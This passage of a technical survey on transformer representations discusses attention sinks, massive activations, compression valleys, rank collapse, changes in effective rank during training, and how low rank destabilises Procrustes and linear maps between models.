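### How closely real models follow the theorem

A compression valley is a run of layers in which the entropy falls sharply and later recovers. An earlier explanation, the information bottleneck, is that the model discards irrelevant detail there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted the length of the first token's vector, the entropy and the strength of attention sinks by layer in six models: Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The entropy fell at the layer where the first token's vector became much longer than the rest. They saw similar patterns on code, general prose and a second set of mathematics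 problems. They tested three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on only one prompt.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculated how much the first token's length and the entropy changed from each layer to the next. The correlation between these changes averaged −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. They report that Llama-3-8B is an exception, and that including it weakens the average correlation and widens the spread. Its first token is already very long in almost every layer, so there are few changes to correlate.

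A strong correlation is expected given the theorem, so it is not independent evidence for the mechanism, but it does confirm that real sinks are long enough for the theorem to matter. The results for Pythia 410M are more informative. In its middle layers, the measured entropy almost equals the theoretical upper limit, and the limit is nearly as close with α set to zero. The length of the first token's vector therefore explains nearly all of the fall in entropy there, without any contribution from alignment.

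Gemma 7B has a valley for a different reason. All its token vectors start out very long, and the ordinary ones then shrink while the first stays long. The theorem covers this case too, because p depends only on the alignment and the ratio of M to R.

### Removing the sink

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether massive activations cause the compression. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted the first layer's MLP update to the first token and left its attention update in place. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02 as it normally does, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in more than one stage. Deleting one stage weakened the compression, and deleting all of them eliminated it.

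The size of the effect depends on the unit of entropy, which is given as bits in the text but as normalised entropy in the plots. Normalised entropy usually means entropy divided by its maximum. For a matrix of rank 500, a normalised entropy of 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 22, whereas 0.5 bits corresponds to about 1.4. A value of 0.02 corresponds to an effective rank close to 1 in either unit. The normalised reading fits the claim better, since a layer with an effective rank of 1.4 would still be heavily compressed. Even 22 is far below 500, so something other than the sink must also keep the spectrum uneven.

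Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report the altered model's loss or accuracy, so their experiment does not show whether the model still works without its sink. Other experiments suggest that it may not. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that setting just the few largest massive activations to zero makes a model collapse. Shi and colleagues masked the largest coordinates of the sink token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 87 to 29 per cent. Masking random coordinates lowered accuracy to 58 per cent. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cautions that the original claim that massive activations are indispensable rested mainly on two models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

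A trained model depends on its sink, but other models may not need one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. They compared the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) with how common attention sinks were and the size of the largest activation.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
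| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Attention with a gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The third design reduced the largest activation to about a fortieth of its usual size, with no loss of quality and almost as many attention sinks. A model can therefore attend strongly to the first token without a huge vector, and attention sinks alone are not evidence that a layer has low rank. Models like these would be a fairer test of how much the sink lowers effective rank, because they work normally without massive activations.

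*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* describes a redesign that splits the residual stream into two parts, one that blocks can overwrite and one that they can only add to. The second part was meant to stay free of outliers, but the trained models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, developed the usual first-token outlier there.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models do not learn massive activations if their attention blocks have explicit bias terms, which give each head an extra learned key and value. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have only part of this bias, because each head has a learned score that absorbs unwanted attention but no value attached to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still find massive activations, attention sinks and low entropy in these models. They suggest that GPT-OSS uses the first token to supply the missing bias. This remains a hypothesis,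 since they did not train a version with the value added.

### The sink in the three forms of activation matrix

The theorem applies to uncentred activations from one text, but comparisons between models usually pool activations from many texts and centre them. Suppose every text has 128 tokens. The first is a sink whose activation vector has length 100 and is nearly identical in every text. The vectors for the other 127 vary independently around zero with a total variance of 1.

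In a pooled matrix of all tokens, one row in 128 is a sink. The mean row has a component of only 100/128, or 0.78, along the sink direction, so centring shortens each sink only from 100 to 99.2. The variance along that direction is (1/128) × (127/128) × 100², or about 77.5, compared with about 1 for all other directions combined. The sink direction therefore still has 98.7 per cent of the variance, almost exactly its share before centring. Adding more texts does not reduce this share, because each text has its own sink.

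The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Wang's measurement. Wang's texts averaged 121 tokens, and the top direction at layer 14 accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variance. One sink token per text, with a norm about 155 times that of a typical token, would produce that share. That ratio is well below the ratios of 1,000 or more that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed in other models.

In a matrix with one averaged vector per text, by contrast, centring removes nearly all of the sink's contribution, because the sink adds 0.78 to every average in the same direction. The remainder depends on how much the sink's length varies between texts. If the standard deviation is 1 per cent, the sink's direction accounts for only about 0.8 per cent of the variance, but at 10 per cent it would account for 44 per cent.

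It also depends on the texts being equal in length, since the sink counts for less in the average of a longer text. If half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 200, the sink direction still has about 89 per cent of the variance after centring. In real texts the tokens share a topic, so the averages vary more than they would if the tokens were independent, and the sink's share of the variance is smaller.

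| Matrix | Sink's share, uncentred | Sink's share, centred |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Averages, equal lengths | 98.7% | 0.8% |
| Averages, 100 or 200 tokens | 98.8% | 89% |
| Last tokens | No sink present | No sink present |
| All tokens except the first | No sink present | No sink present |

Dropping the first token from the pooled matrix removes the dominant direction. If the ordinary variance were spread evenly over 1,024 directions, the effective rank would rise from about 1.2 to 1,024. The variance in real activations is less even, so the rise would be smaller.

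The row to drop is the first token the model processes, which may be an added beginning-of-sequence token rather than the first word. Dropping it may not be enough, because later tokens can also be sinks. If one text in ten also had a period with a vector of length 100, dropping every first token would still leave about 89 per cent of the variance along the sink direction. A matrix of last tokens can also contain sinks when some texts are single sentences, because the last token may then be the text's first period.

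## Other causes of low rank

Neutralising the sink tokens greatly raises a layer's effective rank, but not to the layer's full width. In Wang's results for Qwen3-0.6B, giving every row the same length raised layer 14's effective rank from 1.06 to 309, out of a maximum of 1,024. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the sink from forming in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy still reached only about half its maximum, assuming the likelier interpretation of their units. Ordinary tokens must therefore favour some directions over others. The architecture, the choice of texts and the course of training all contribute to this.

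### Attention averages tokens

An attention head scores every pair of tokens and converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then replaces the token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors it can attend to, multiplied by a learned matrix. Repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that all token vectors converge to one vector in a network with only attention, under certain conditions on its weights and inputs. Their network has no MLP blocks or skip connections (the "x +" in the equations of the residual stream).

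Three tokens with two coordinates each are enough to show the effect. Each token has a weight of 1/2 on itself and 1/4 on each of the others.

| Rounds of averaging | Token A | Token B | Token C | Effective rank, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | (0, 0) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (3, 3) | 1.33 |
| 2 | (4.5, 3.75) | (3.75, 4.5) | (3.75, 3.75) | 1.04 |
| 3 | (4.13, 3.94) | (3.94, 4.13) | (3.94, 3.94) | 1.003 |

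The average stays at (4, 4), and each round divides every token's distance from it by four. With centring, the effective rank is 1.75 in every row of the table, because shrinking all the deviations equally does not change their relative sizes. This kind of collapse shows up only in an uncentred measure. A sink differs because its direction still dominates a centred matrix of all tokens.

Real attention can converge much faster than this example, because its weights depend on the tokens. Let r be the size of the tokens' deviations from a common vector. For one head, Dong and colleagues show that the next layer's deviations are at most

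r_next ≤ c · r³

where c depends on the size of the weight matrices. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, three layers reduce the deviations to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

The cube comes from the way attention computes its weights. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so one token's weights can differ from another's only through products of two deviations from the vector that all tokens share, which are of size r². Applying weights that differ by about r² to deviations of size r gives new deviations of about r³. The bound guarantees shrinkage only if c · r² is below 1, but Dong and colleagues report that their networks also collapsed well outside this range.

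With skip connections, each token keeps its old vector and adds the average to it. In the example, the deviations grow by a factor of 1.25 per layer instead of shrinking to a quarter, so the tokens never merge. But the shared average doubles at each layer, so the uncentred effective rank still falls to 1.32 after three layers. Real attention blocks can avoid this build-up because their learned matrices can turn the shared part in a new direction at each layer.

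Dong and colleagues explain how skip connections protect against rank collapse by expanding the network into paths. At every layer, a path goes through either one of the H heads or the skip connection. With L layers, L!/(k!(L−k)!) × H^k paths pass through exactly k heads, and the one path that passes through none leaves the original vectors unchanged. Without skip connections, every path passes through L heads. The formal guarantee is weak because it shows only that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the deviations do not shrink at any depth. The simplest such setting makes every attention block output zero. Dong and colleagues leave a tight lower bound as an open problem. Their experiments are more persuasive. In three architectures, both before and after training, pure attention collapsed quickly and the complete transformer did not. MLP blocks only slow the collapse, by stretching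 the differences between tokens.

### Normalisation before or after the block

Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) supports part of this with a proof that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation with its usual initial settings leaves the exact rank of a matrix unchanged. Effective rank can still change enormously, as Wang's figures show. Where the normalisation sits also matters. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the stream after each addition, while most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the block's input:

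Post-Norm: x′ = Norm(x + f(x))

Pre-Norm: x′ = x + f(Norm(x))

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes rank collapse, in which the tokens of a text become nearly identical, as the main failure of Post-Norm. In 48-layer models that collapsed during training, the gradients (which are used to adjust the weights) vanished in the earlier layers, which may be why training could not reverse the collapse. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) models tokens as particles moving on a sphere and finds that the type of normalisation controls how fast they cluster.

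Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, attributes low rank to the size of each block's contribution relative to the skip connection. This is the rank of the Jacobian, a matrix of how each coordinate of the network's output responds to a small change in each coordinate of its input. If the Jacobian has high rank, changes in many different input directions still reach the output. The activations of the same network can have high or low rank regardless of the Jacobian's rank. Everett uses the unsquared formula and studies networks of MLP blocks without attention, mostly before training.

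The signal loses some rank in each block, while the skip connection carries a full-rank copy around the block. Under Pre-Norm, the stream grows with the square root of depth while each block's output stays about the same size. Each successive block therefore changes the stream proportionally less, and the rank levels off. Post-Norm rescales the stream to a fixed length at every layer, so each block keeps the same relative weight and keeps removing rank. At a depth of 384, the accumulated contribution of the blocks was 14 times the size of the skip path under Post-Norm and 2.4 times under Pre-Norm.

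The derivative of the normalisation step removes one direction from the Jacobian, but this does not seem to cause the collapse in rank. When Everett blocked that part of the derivative while leaving the network's output unchanged, the rank collapsed just as before. The removed directions accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the full rank.

Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Accuracy dropped towards chance in networks where the Jacobian's initial effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent of the width. Under Pre-Norm, the rank stayed above 20 per cent and all the networks trained successfully. The drawback is that the deep blocks of a Pre-Norm network barely change the stream. Since most current language models use Pre-Norm, Post-Norm collapse is unlikely to explain low rank in their middle layers.

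### A shared mean and oversized coordinates

Pre-Norm activations can still be concentrated if they share a large average vector. Everett identifies the non-linear function inside the MLP block as one source of this average. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs are positive on average. For random inputs, the average accounts for 1/π (32 per cent) of the outputs' mean squared length with ReLU, and 12 per cent with SiLU, which many recent models use.

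If the block added these outputs directly to the stream, every layer would push all inputs in a common direction, and the shared mean would grow in proportion to depth. Standard blocks first multiply the outputs by a second matrix, which sends each layer's average in a different random direction, so the shared mean grows only roughly as the square root of depth. In untrained networks with 512 layers and a width of 256, the top direction carried nearly all of the squared length with one matrix per block and 70 per cent with two. With tanh, whose outputs average zero, it carried 8 per cent.

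Everett reports that the two-matrix network keeps an effective rank of about half its width, again calculated from unsquared singular values. If the values are squared, the effective rank cannot exceed about 10 out of 256, because the largest squared value accounts for 70 per cent of the total. Centring the activations would give a far higher rank, because it removes their shared mean.

Oversized coordinates can lower the effective rank even after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of how unevenly a model uses its space, as Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. Centring removes such a coordinate only if it is constant. Suppose one coordinate out of 1,024 has a standard deviation of 30 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate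 holds 47 per cent of the variance and reduces the effective rank from 1,024 to about 80. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation restores the full value. Scaling all rows to the same length, as Wang did, corrects for a few very long tokens but not for a coordinate that is large on every token.

### Narrow data

The choice of texts can also cause low rank. For example, the template "The capital of … is" can be filled in with 50 countries to make 50 texts. In a GPT-style model, a token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token, so "The", "capital" and "of" have the same three vectors in every text. In a matrix that pools the vectors of all tokens, these words add 150 rows, of which only three are distinct. A matrix of only the final "is" vectors has 50 different rows, so its rank after centring is at most 49, whatever the model's width.

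Pooling all positions of a template can also lower the effective rank, because the largest differences may be between positions. Suppose a template has ten tokens, and the differences between positions have nine times the variance of the differences between texts at the same position. The ten position averages span at most nine directions after centring, and these account for at least 90 per cent of the variance. The effective rank is then at most about 20, even in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Keeping a single position from each text removes the differences between positions, but the remaining variation comes only from the inserted words. It also leaves fewer rows, and small samples bias the estimate downwards.

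Skean and colleagues tested how unusual texts affect Pythia 410M by measuring prompt entropy, their term for the entropy of the spectrum for a single text's tokens. Repeating more of the tokens sharply lowered prompt entropy in the middle layers. Replacing tokens with random ones raised it, mostly in the first few layers. Longer texts had higher entropy, although the increase was slower after normalising for length. They interpret the effect of repetition as the model recognising a pattern and discarding the redundancy. Entropy should fall somewhat even without such a process, because repeated tokens start from identical embeddings and add less variety to the stream.

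### Rank during training

Training changes effective rank even when the texts used to measure it stay the same. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the last layer's last-token vectors during the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, and found that it fell, rose and fell again. They call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The first fall was rapid and happened while the learning rate was still rising. They also fitted a power law to the variances. Its exponent, which is larger when variance falls off faster from one direction to the next, went through the same three phases.

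The same sequence appeared in the intermediate layers. Late in its training, OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and contraction, so there may be more than three phases.

Li and colleagues examined what the Pythia models learned in each phase by comparing their predictions with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest matching string in the training data and predicts whatever followed it. Agreement with the lookup model peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose in both later phases, whereas accuracy on factual questions rose mainly in the last. These are correlations over time, and many other things change during training.

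Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained with the same type of loss. All three appeared only if some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in language models, where a few words are very frequent and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. After pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences raised the rank, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it.

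Sink formation does not explain these phases, because a matrix of last tokens leaves out the first token. The sink develops on its own schedule during training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the first token's long vector, the attention sinks and the compression valley all emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and persisted. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) fed Pythia checkpoints 512 random tokens at a time and found that prompt entropy was flat across layers at the start of training. Compression developed later in training, near the final layers, so the untrained architecture does not produce it.

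### Does the compression valley discard detail?

Skean and colleagues proposed the information-bottleneck explanation of the mid-layer valley. Their main evidence is that the best intermediate layer outperformed the last layer by 2 to 16 per cent on average across 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. They also found that the valley was deeper in larger Pythia models and almost absent in BERT, whose tokens can attend to text on both sides. The valley also appeared in AIM, an image model that predicts patches in order. They therefore attribute it to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the preceding ones.

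Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the valley to the sink. The contrast with BERT also fits their explanation, because the first token in an autoregressive model can attend only to itself, which helps it acquire its constant vector. Another result from Skean and colleagues fits this explanation better than it fits their own. They measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, but a sharp drop after the model added these outputs to the residual stream. Skean and colleagues suggest that the addition filters out noise. A long vector that stays in the stream while the blocks make small updates would produce the same pattern.

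Dropping the first token's row should help distinguish these explanations. The valley should remain if the model discards detail, because the ordinary tokens themselves would occupy fewer directions in the middle layers, but it should mostly disappear if the sink causes it. The usual measurement, which includes that row, can hardly distinguish the two. With a sink of length 1,000 and 500 ordinary tokens of length 1, the effective rank is 1.007 if the ordinary tokens spread evenly over 500 directions and 1.005 if they spread evenly over only five.

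The most relevant evidence is indirect. Preventing the sink removed most of the drop in LLaMA3 8B, but it also changed the input to every later layer, so it is not equivalent to dropping a row from an unaltered model's matrix. The middle layers had a higher dimension than the last layer in Chun and colleagues' last-token matrices and in Wang's length-normalised matrix, but these matrices combine many texts, while the valley concerns tokens within one text. All three results favour the sink as the main cause of the valley, though they do not rule out some additional compression of ordinary tokens.

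Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still allow that compression may be useful. They confirm that embedding tasks work best at 25 to 75 per cent of a model's depth, and suggest that the model compresses through massive activations. That suggestion is doubtful, because the sink's vector is almost the same for every text and so cannot help a classifier tell texts apart, and making it longer does not change the ordinary tokens' vectors. The middle layers may be good for embeddings for reasons largely unrelated to the valley. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that embedding quality did not peak where entropy was lowest.

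The link between entropy and quality is no clearer in fine-tuned models. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions adapted for embedding tasks. Both adapted versions were less sensitive than the original to small changes in the text, such as swapped characters, but one had higher prompt entropy and the other had lower.

### Does higher rank mean a better model?

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models to test whether rank tracks performance. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens with varying batch sizes, learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The main measure was the unsquared effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for each vocabulary item.

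Models with higher effective rank generally had lower loss, with many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from about 40 to 80 per cent of its maximum. The worst models were not those with the lowest rank, and some with high rank did poorly because they had trained on few tokens in large batches. Larger batches consistently raised the rank but did not always improve performance, and weaker weight decay lowered the rank with mixed effects on performance. Rank and loss can therefore be correlated because both depend on the same training settings.

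Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for the smallest Pythia models' decline in performance late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model that differed in configuration from Pythia-14M only in how its attention and MLP blocks were arranged. Pythia's loss worsened as its effective rank dropped abruptly, while the OLMo model showed neither change. Another OLMo model of that size, trained on fewer tokens in smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank and still did not get worse. Low rank was harmful, however, when Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights at lower numerical precision, which badly damaged the models whose rank had collapsed most.

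In a more extreme case, the activations of Everett's single-matrix image classifiers had an effective rank of about two before training. With Pre-Norm, these networks still came within one percentage point of the two-matrix networks' best accuracy at every depth up to 1,000 layers, though the task, CIFAR-10, is easy.

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of activations, using the last token's vector in the final layer. This rank varied little between training settings, correlated little with the rank of the unembedding matrix, and did not account for the differences in performance.

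## What low rank does to rotations and linear maps

A low effective rank makes a model harder to map onto another one. Rotations and linear regressions fail in different ways, and whitening, the usual remedy, also has a drawback.

### The Procrustes rotation

Let X be one model's activation matrix and Y the other's, with matching rows, both centred and of the same width. The Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

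‖XQ − Y‖²

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. Q must be orthogonal, which makes it a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two ("rotation" covers all of these below). Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so ‖XQ‖² equals ‖X‖² and Q affects only the last term. The best Q is the one that makes this trace as large as possible.

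The matrix C = XᵀY is the cross-covariance (up to division by the number of rows, which has no effect on Q). An entry of C is far from zero if one coordinate of the first model varies together with one coordinate of the second. The singular value decomposition factors C as

C = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the first model, and the columns of V are their partners in the second. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly each pair varies together. The trace then becomes tr(SZ), with Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is the sum of s_i Z_ii, so it cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that limit when Z is the identity matrix, and therefore

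Q = U Vᵀ

The map sends each direction in U to the corresponding direction in V. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

The centred three-token table from the first section, with rows (6, 0, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, −1, 0), illustrates this. Suppose a second model has the same vectors after a quarter turn, (0, 6, 0), (−1, −3, 0) and (1, −3, 0). The only nonzero entries of C are 54, which links the first model's first coordinate to the second model's second, and −2, which links the first model's second coordinate to the second model's first. Q has 1 and −1 in those positions and maps all three rows exactly. Its entries don't show that one match is based on 27 times as much covariance as the other.

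When two models' activations are perfectly correlated along a pair of directions, s_i is proportional to the product of the two standard deviations. The spectrum of C is therefore more uneven than the spectrum of either activation matrix. In the earlier width-1,024 example, where one direction has 99.5 per cent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the largest singular value of the activations is 451 times each of the others. If both models have this spectrum, the corresponding ratio in C is about 204,000.

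### Models of different widths

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) maps nine smaller Pythia models, with widths from 128 to 4,096, into the 5,120-coordinate space of Pythia-12B, using one last-token vector for each of 26,074 exam questions. Each map W has one row for each coordinate of the smaller model, and the rows are perpendicular and have length 1. W therefore preserves all distances, so the derivation above still gives W = UVᵀ, although C is no longer square. After mapping, the narrowest model's vectors still span at most 128 of the 5,120 dimensions.

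Mapping from a wide model to a narrow one is harder. The map has to discard some directions, and the choice of directions changes ‖XW‖², so maximising the trace no longer minimises the error.

Sawmya and colleagues checked their maps with two scores that measure how well a map preserves the geometry of the original activations. If such a test compares a model's vectors before and after mapping, any map that preserves all distances gets a perfect score, so a high score cannot show that two models agree. Their main result on model size is that fewer than 5 per cent of the features a sparse autoencoder found in the largest model were active in models below 200 million parameters, while about 95 per cent were active at 410 million. The smaller models may lack those features, but a poor map would also leave them inactive, and high scores on such a test cannot rule that out.

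### Maps that can stretch

A rotation cannot change how the variance is divided among directions. Suppose two models encode the same two properties perfectly, each property along its own axis. The standard deviations are 10 and 1 in one model, and 1 and 10 in the other. The best rotation, even with an overall scale factor, explains only (10 × 1 + 1 × 10)² / (101 × 101) ≈ 3.9 per cent of the variance. A linear map that can stretch each axis separately explains all of it.

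An affine map has this freedom. It predicts y as xM + b, where M can be any matrix and b aligns the means. For centred data, least squares gives

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

At width 1,024, M has about a million free entries, roughly twice as many as a rotation has free angles, so it needs more data. Ridge regression adds a penalty γ‖M‖² on large entries, which changes the solution to

M = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Rank-limited regression instead requires M to have rank k or less. To solve it, one fits ordinary least squares, finds the k directions in which the predictions vary most, and discards the predictions along all others.

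The remaining option is to whiten both sets of activations, fit a rotation between them, and then undo the whitening of the target. With Σ_X and Σ_Y for the covariance matrices, the combined map is

M = Σ_X^(−1/2) Q Σ_Y^(1/2)

Only the middle step is a rotation. The combined map can also stretch and shear. If Y is an exact, invertible linear function of X, the combined map recovers that function, as regression does.

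| Map | Can undo | Cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | A different choice of axes | Differences in size or in relative variance |
| Rotation with one scale factor | The same, and overall size | Differences in relative variance |
| Affine | Any invertible linear change and any offset | Non-linear differences |
| Ridge | The same, where variance is well above the penalty | Differences along weak directions |
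| Rank-limited | Linear differences within k directions | Anything outside them |
| Whitened rotation | Any invertible linear change and any offset | Non-linear differences |

### Zero singular values make the rotation arbitrary

If s_i is zero, the value of Z_ii does not affect the trace. In the three-token example, the third coordinate is zero throughout, so Q fits equally well whether it preserves or reverses the third axis. With two zero singular values, Q can rotate a plane by any angle without changing the fit, and with k of them, k(k − 1)/2 angles are free.

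The best-fitting rotation is not unique whenever there are fewer rows than coordinates. A centred matrix of 500 rows has a rank of at most 499, which in a 1,024-coordinate model leaves at least 525 zero singular values and at least 137,550 of the rotation's 523,776 angles free. Standard software sets the free angles without a warning, and two programs can return different rotations with the same error. These rotations give different results only on new text. The last-token vectors of the 50 capital-city sentences in the previous section would determine the map in at most 49 directions, so a map fitted on them would send most of each vector from ordinary prose in an arbitrary direction.

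A more cautious version keeps only the columns of U and V with nonzero singular values, so it sends the undetermined directions to zero. *Sharp Frobenius-Norm Perturbation Bounds for Subunitary and Positive Polar Factors* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) notes that this version jumps whenever the rank changes. If the rank goes from r to s, the map changes by at least √|r − s| in Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Noise that raises the rank from 499 to 1,023 therefore changes the map by at least 22.9, however faint the noise is, while a full rotation matrix of this width has a Frobenius norm of 32.

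### Noise turns the weak directions most

Real singular values are rarely exactly zero, so the more common trouble is that they are small compared with the noise. Take just two pairs of directions, i and j, and use them as axes, so that C is diagonal with entries s_i and s_j. Noise adds a matrix E. If Q turns the plane by an angle φ, the trace is

cos φ (s_i + s_j + E_ii + E_jj) + sin φ (E_ji − E_ij)

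This is largest when

tan φ = (E_ji − E_ij) / (s_i + s_j + E_ii + E_jj)

When the noise is small, the angle is approximately (E_ji − E_ij)/(s_i + s_j), the difference between two noise entries divided by the sum of two singular values. *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD* (2026), a paper on networks that predict object rotations, derives this first-order formula for 3×3 matrices.

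Suppose the singular values are 1, 0.001 and 0.001, and the noise difference is 0.01 in every plane. The rotation in the plane of the first and second directions is 0.01/1.001, or about 0.01 radian (0.6 degrees). For the second and third directions, the formula gives 0.01/0.002, or 5 radians, which is too large for a small-angle approximation. The exact expression gives 79 degrees if the diagonal noise is zero, 40 degrees if it adds up to 0.01 and 129 degrees if it adds up to −0.01. The data therefore don't determine the rotation in that plane.

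Even a rotation of 0.01 radian can matter. If both models have the same spectrum and agree perfectly, these singular values correspond to standard deviations of 1, 0.032 and 0.032. Rotating a unit vector from the top direction toward a weak one by 0.01 radian adds 0.01 to the weak coordinate, about a third of that coordinate's standard deviation.

Published bounds support this account. The standard one, which Xu and Zhang attribute to Li and Sun, applies when noise leaves the rank r unchanged:

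‖Q − Q̃‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (s_r + s̃_r)

The tilde marks the noisy version, and s_r is the smallest nonzero singular value. With three singular values near 1 and noise of size 0.01, the rotation can change by at most about 0.01. If the smallest singular value is 0.001 both before and after the noise, the bound rises to 10. That bound is uninformative because two 3×3 rotations can't differ by more than 3.46 on this measure.

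A 1995 theorem by Li, restated in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019), gives the same factor for square matrices of full rank when differences are measured by the largest change to any vector of length 1. Xu and Zhang show that this guarantee fails when the rank is deficient. In their example, two 3×3 matrices of rank two differ by 0.685 on this measure and the factor is exactly 1, but their maps differ by 0.720.

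A single weak direction does little harm, because a rotation turns in a plane, and a plane takes two directions. *Perturbation bounds on the polar decomposition* bounds the change in the rotation for real matrices using the sum of the two smallest singular values. With singular values of 1, 1 and 0.001 and noise of 0.0005, it limits the change to about 0.001, whereas the Li–Sun bound allows about 0.5. The bound requires the noise to be smaller than the smallest singular value, because larger noise could reverse the weak direction. A layer with one dominant direction is the bad case, since it has a thousand weak directions, and pairs of them define half a million planes.

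*Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026), which applies Procrustes maps to neural representations, uses a bound that depends on the smallest gap between neighbouring singular values instead of their sum, which is stricter than necessary. If all singular values equal 1, the gap is zero and the bound is useless, even though the rotation is then at its most stable. Small gaps make the individual columns of U and V unstable, but their errors cancel in the rotation UVᵀ.

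In practice, the amount of instability depends on the kind of noise. The example assumed equally strong noise in every entry of C, but sampling noise is weaker in the weak planes because it is proportional to the product of the two directions' standard deviations. With 10,000 independent rows, the noise between two weak directions in the example would be about 0.032 × 0.032/100, or 0.00001. This turns their plane by less than 0.01 radian, so with enough data, low effective rank alone does not make a rotation unreliable.

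Noise is damaging when it stays the same size while the signal shrinks. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are about 10⁻⁷ of the largest singular value, which is about 2 per cent of each weak singular value in the width-1,024 example. This error is tolerable, and 64-bit arithmetic makes it negligible. Activations in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are riskier because the format can represent numbers near 1,000 only in steps of 4. Small variations in the sink token's vector from text to text can also outweigh the covariance of ordinary tokens. If the sink vector is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary token's vector and varies by 1 per cent, the variation is ten times the length of the ordinary vector.

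Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, asked how well a rotation can fit when two sets of points have nearly the same inner products (the dot products between pairs of rows). Let ε² be the size of the difference between the two tables of inner products. If ε is at most 0.71 times the smallest singular value of X, some rotation satisfies

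‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ 2.41 ε² / (smallest singular value of X)

They also show that dividing by the smallest singular value is unavoidable. In their example, the two sets differ only in their last singular value, which is δ in one and √(δ² + ε²) in the other, so the best rotation leaves an error of √(δ² + ε²) − δ. With ε = 0.007, the error is 0.000025 for δ = 1 and 0.0022 for δ = 0.01, about 90 times as large for the same disagreement in inner products. Two models can therefore agree closely on which inputs are similar even when no rotation closely aligns their weak directions, those with small singular values.

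### A high score from one direction

Researchers usually judge a map by the share of the target's variance it explains. In the width-1,024 example, this share is nearly the same for a perfect map and a useless one.

| Treatment of the 1,023 weak directions | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Maps them perfectly | 100% |
| Predicts zero for all of them | 99.5% |
| Rotates them at random | 99.0% |

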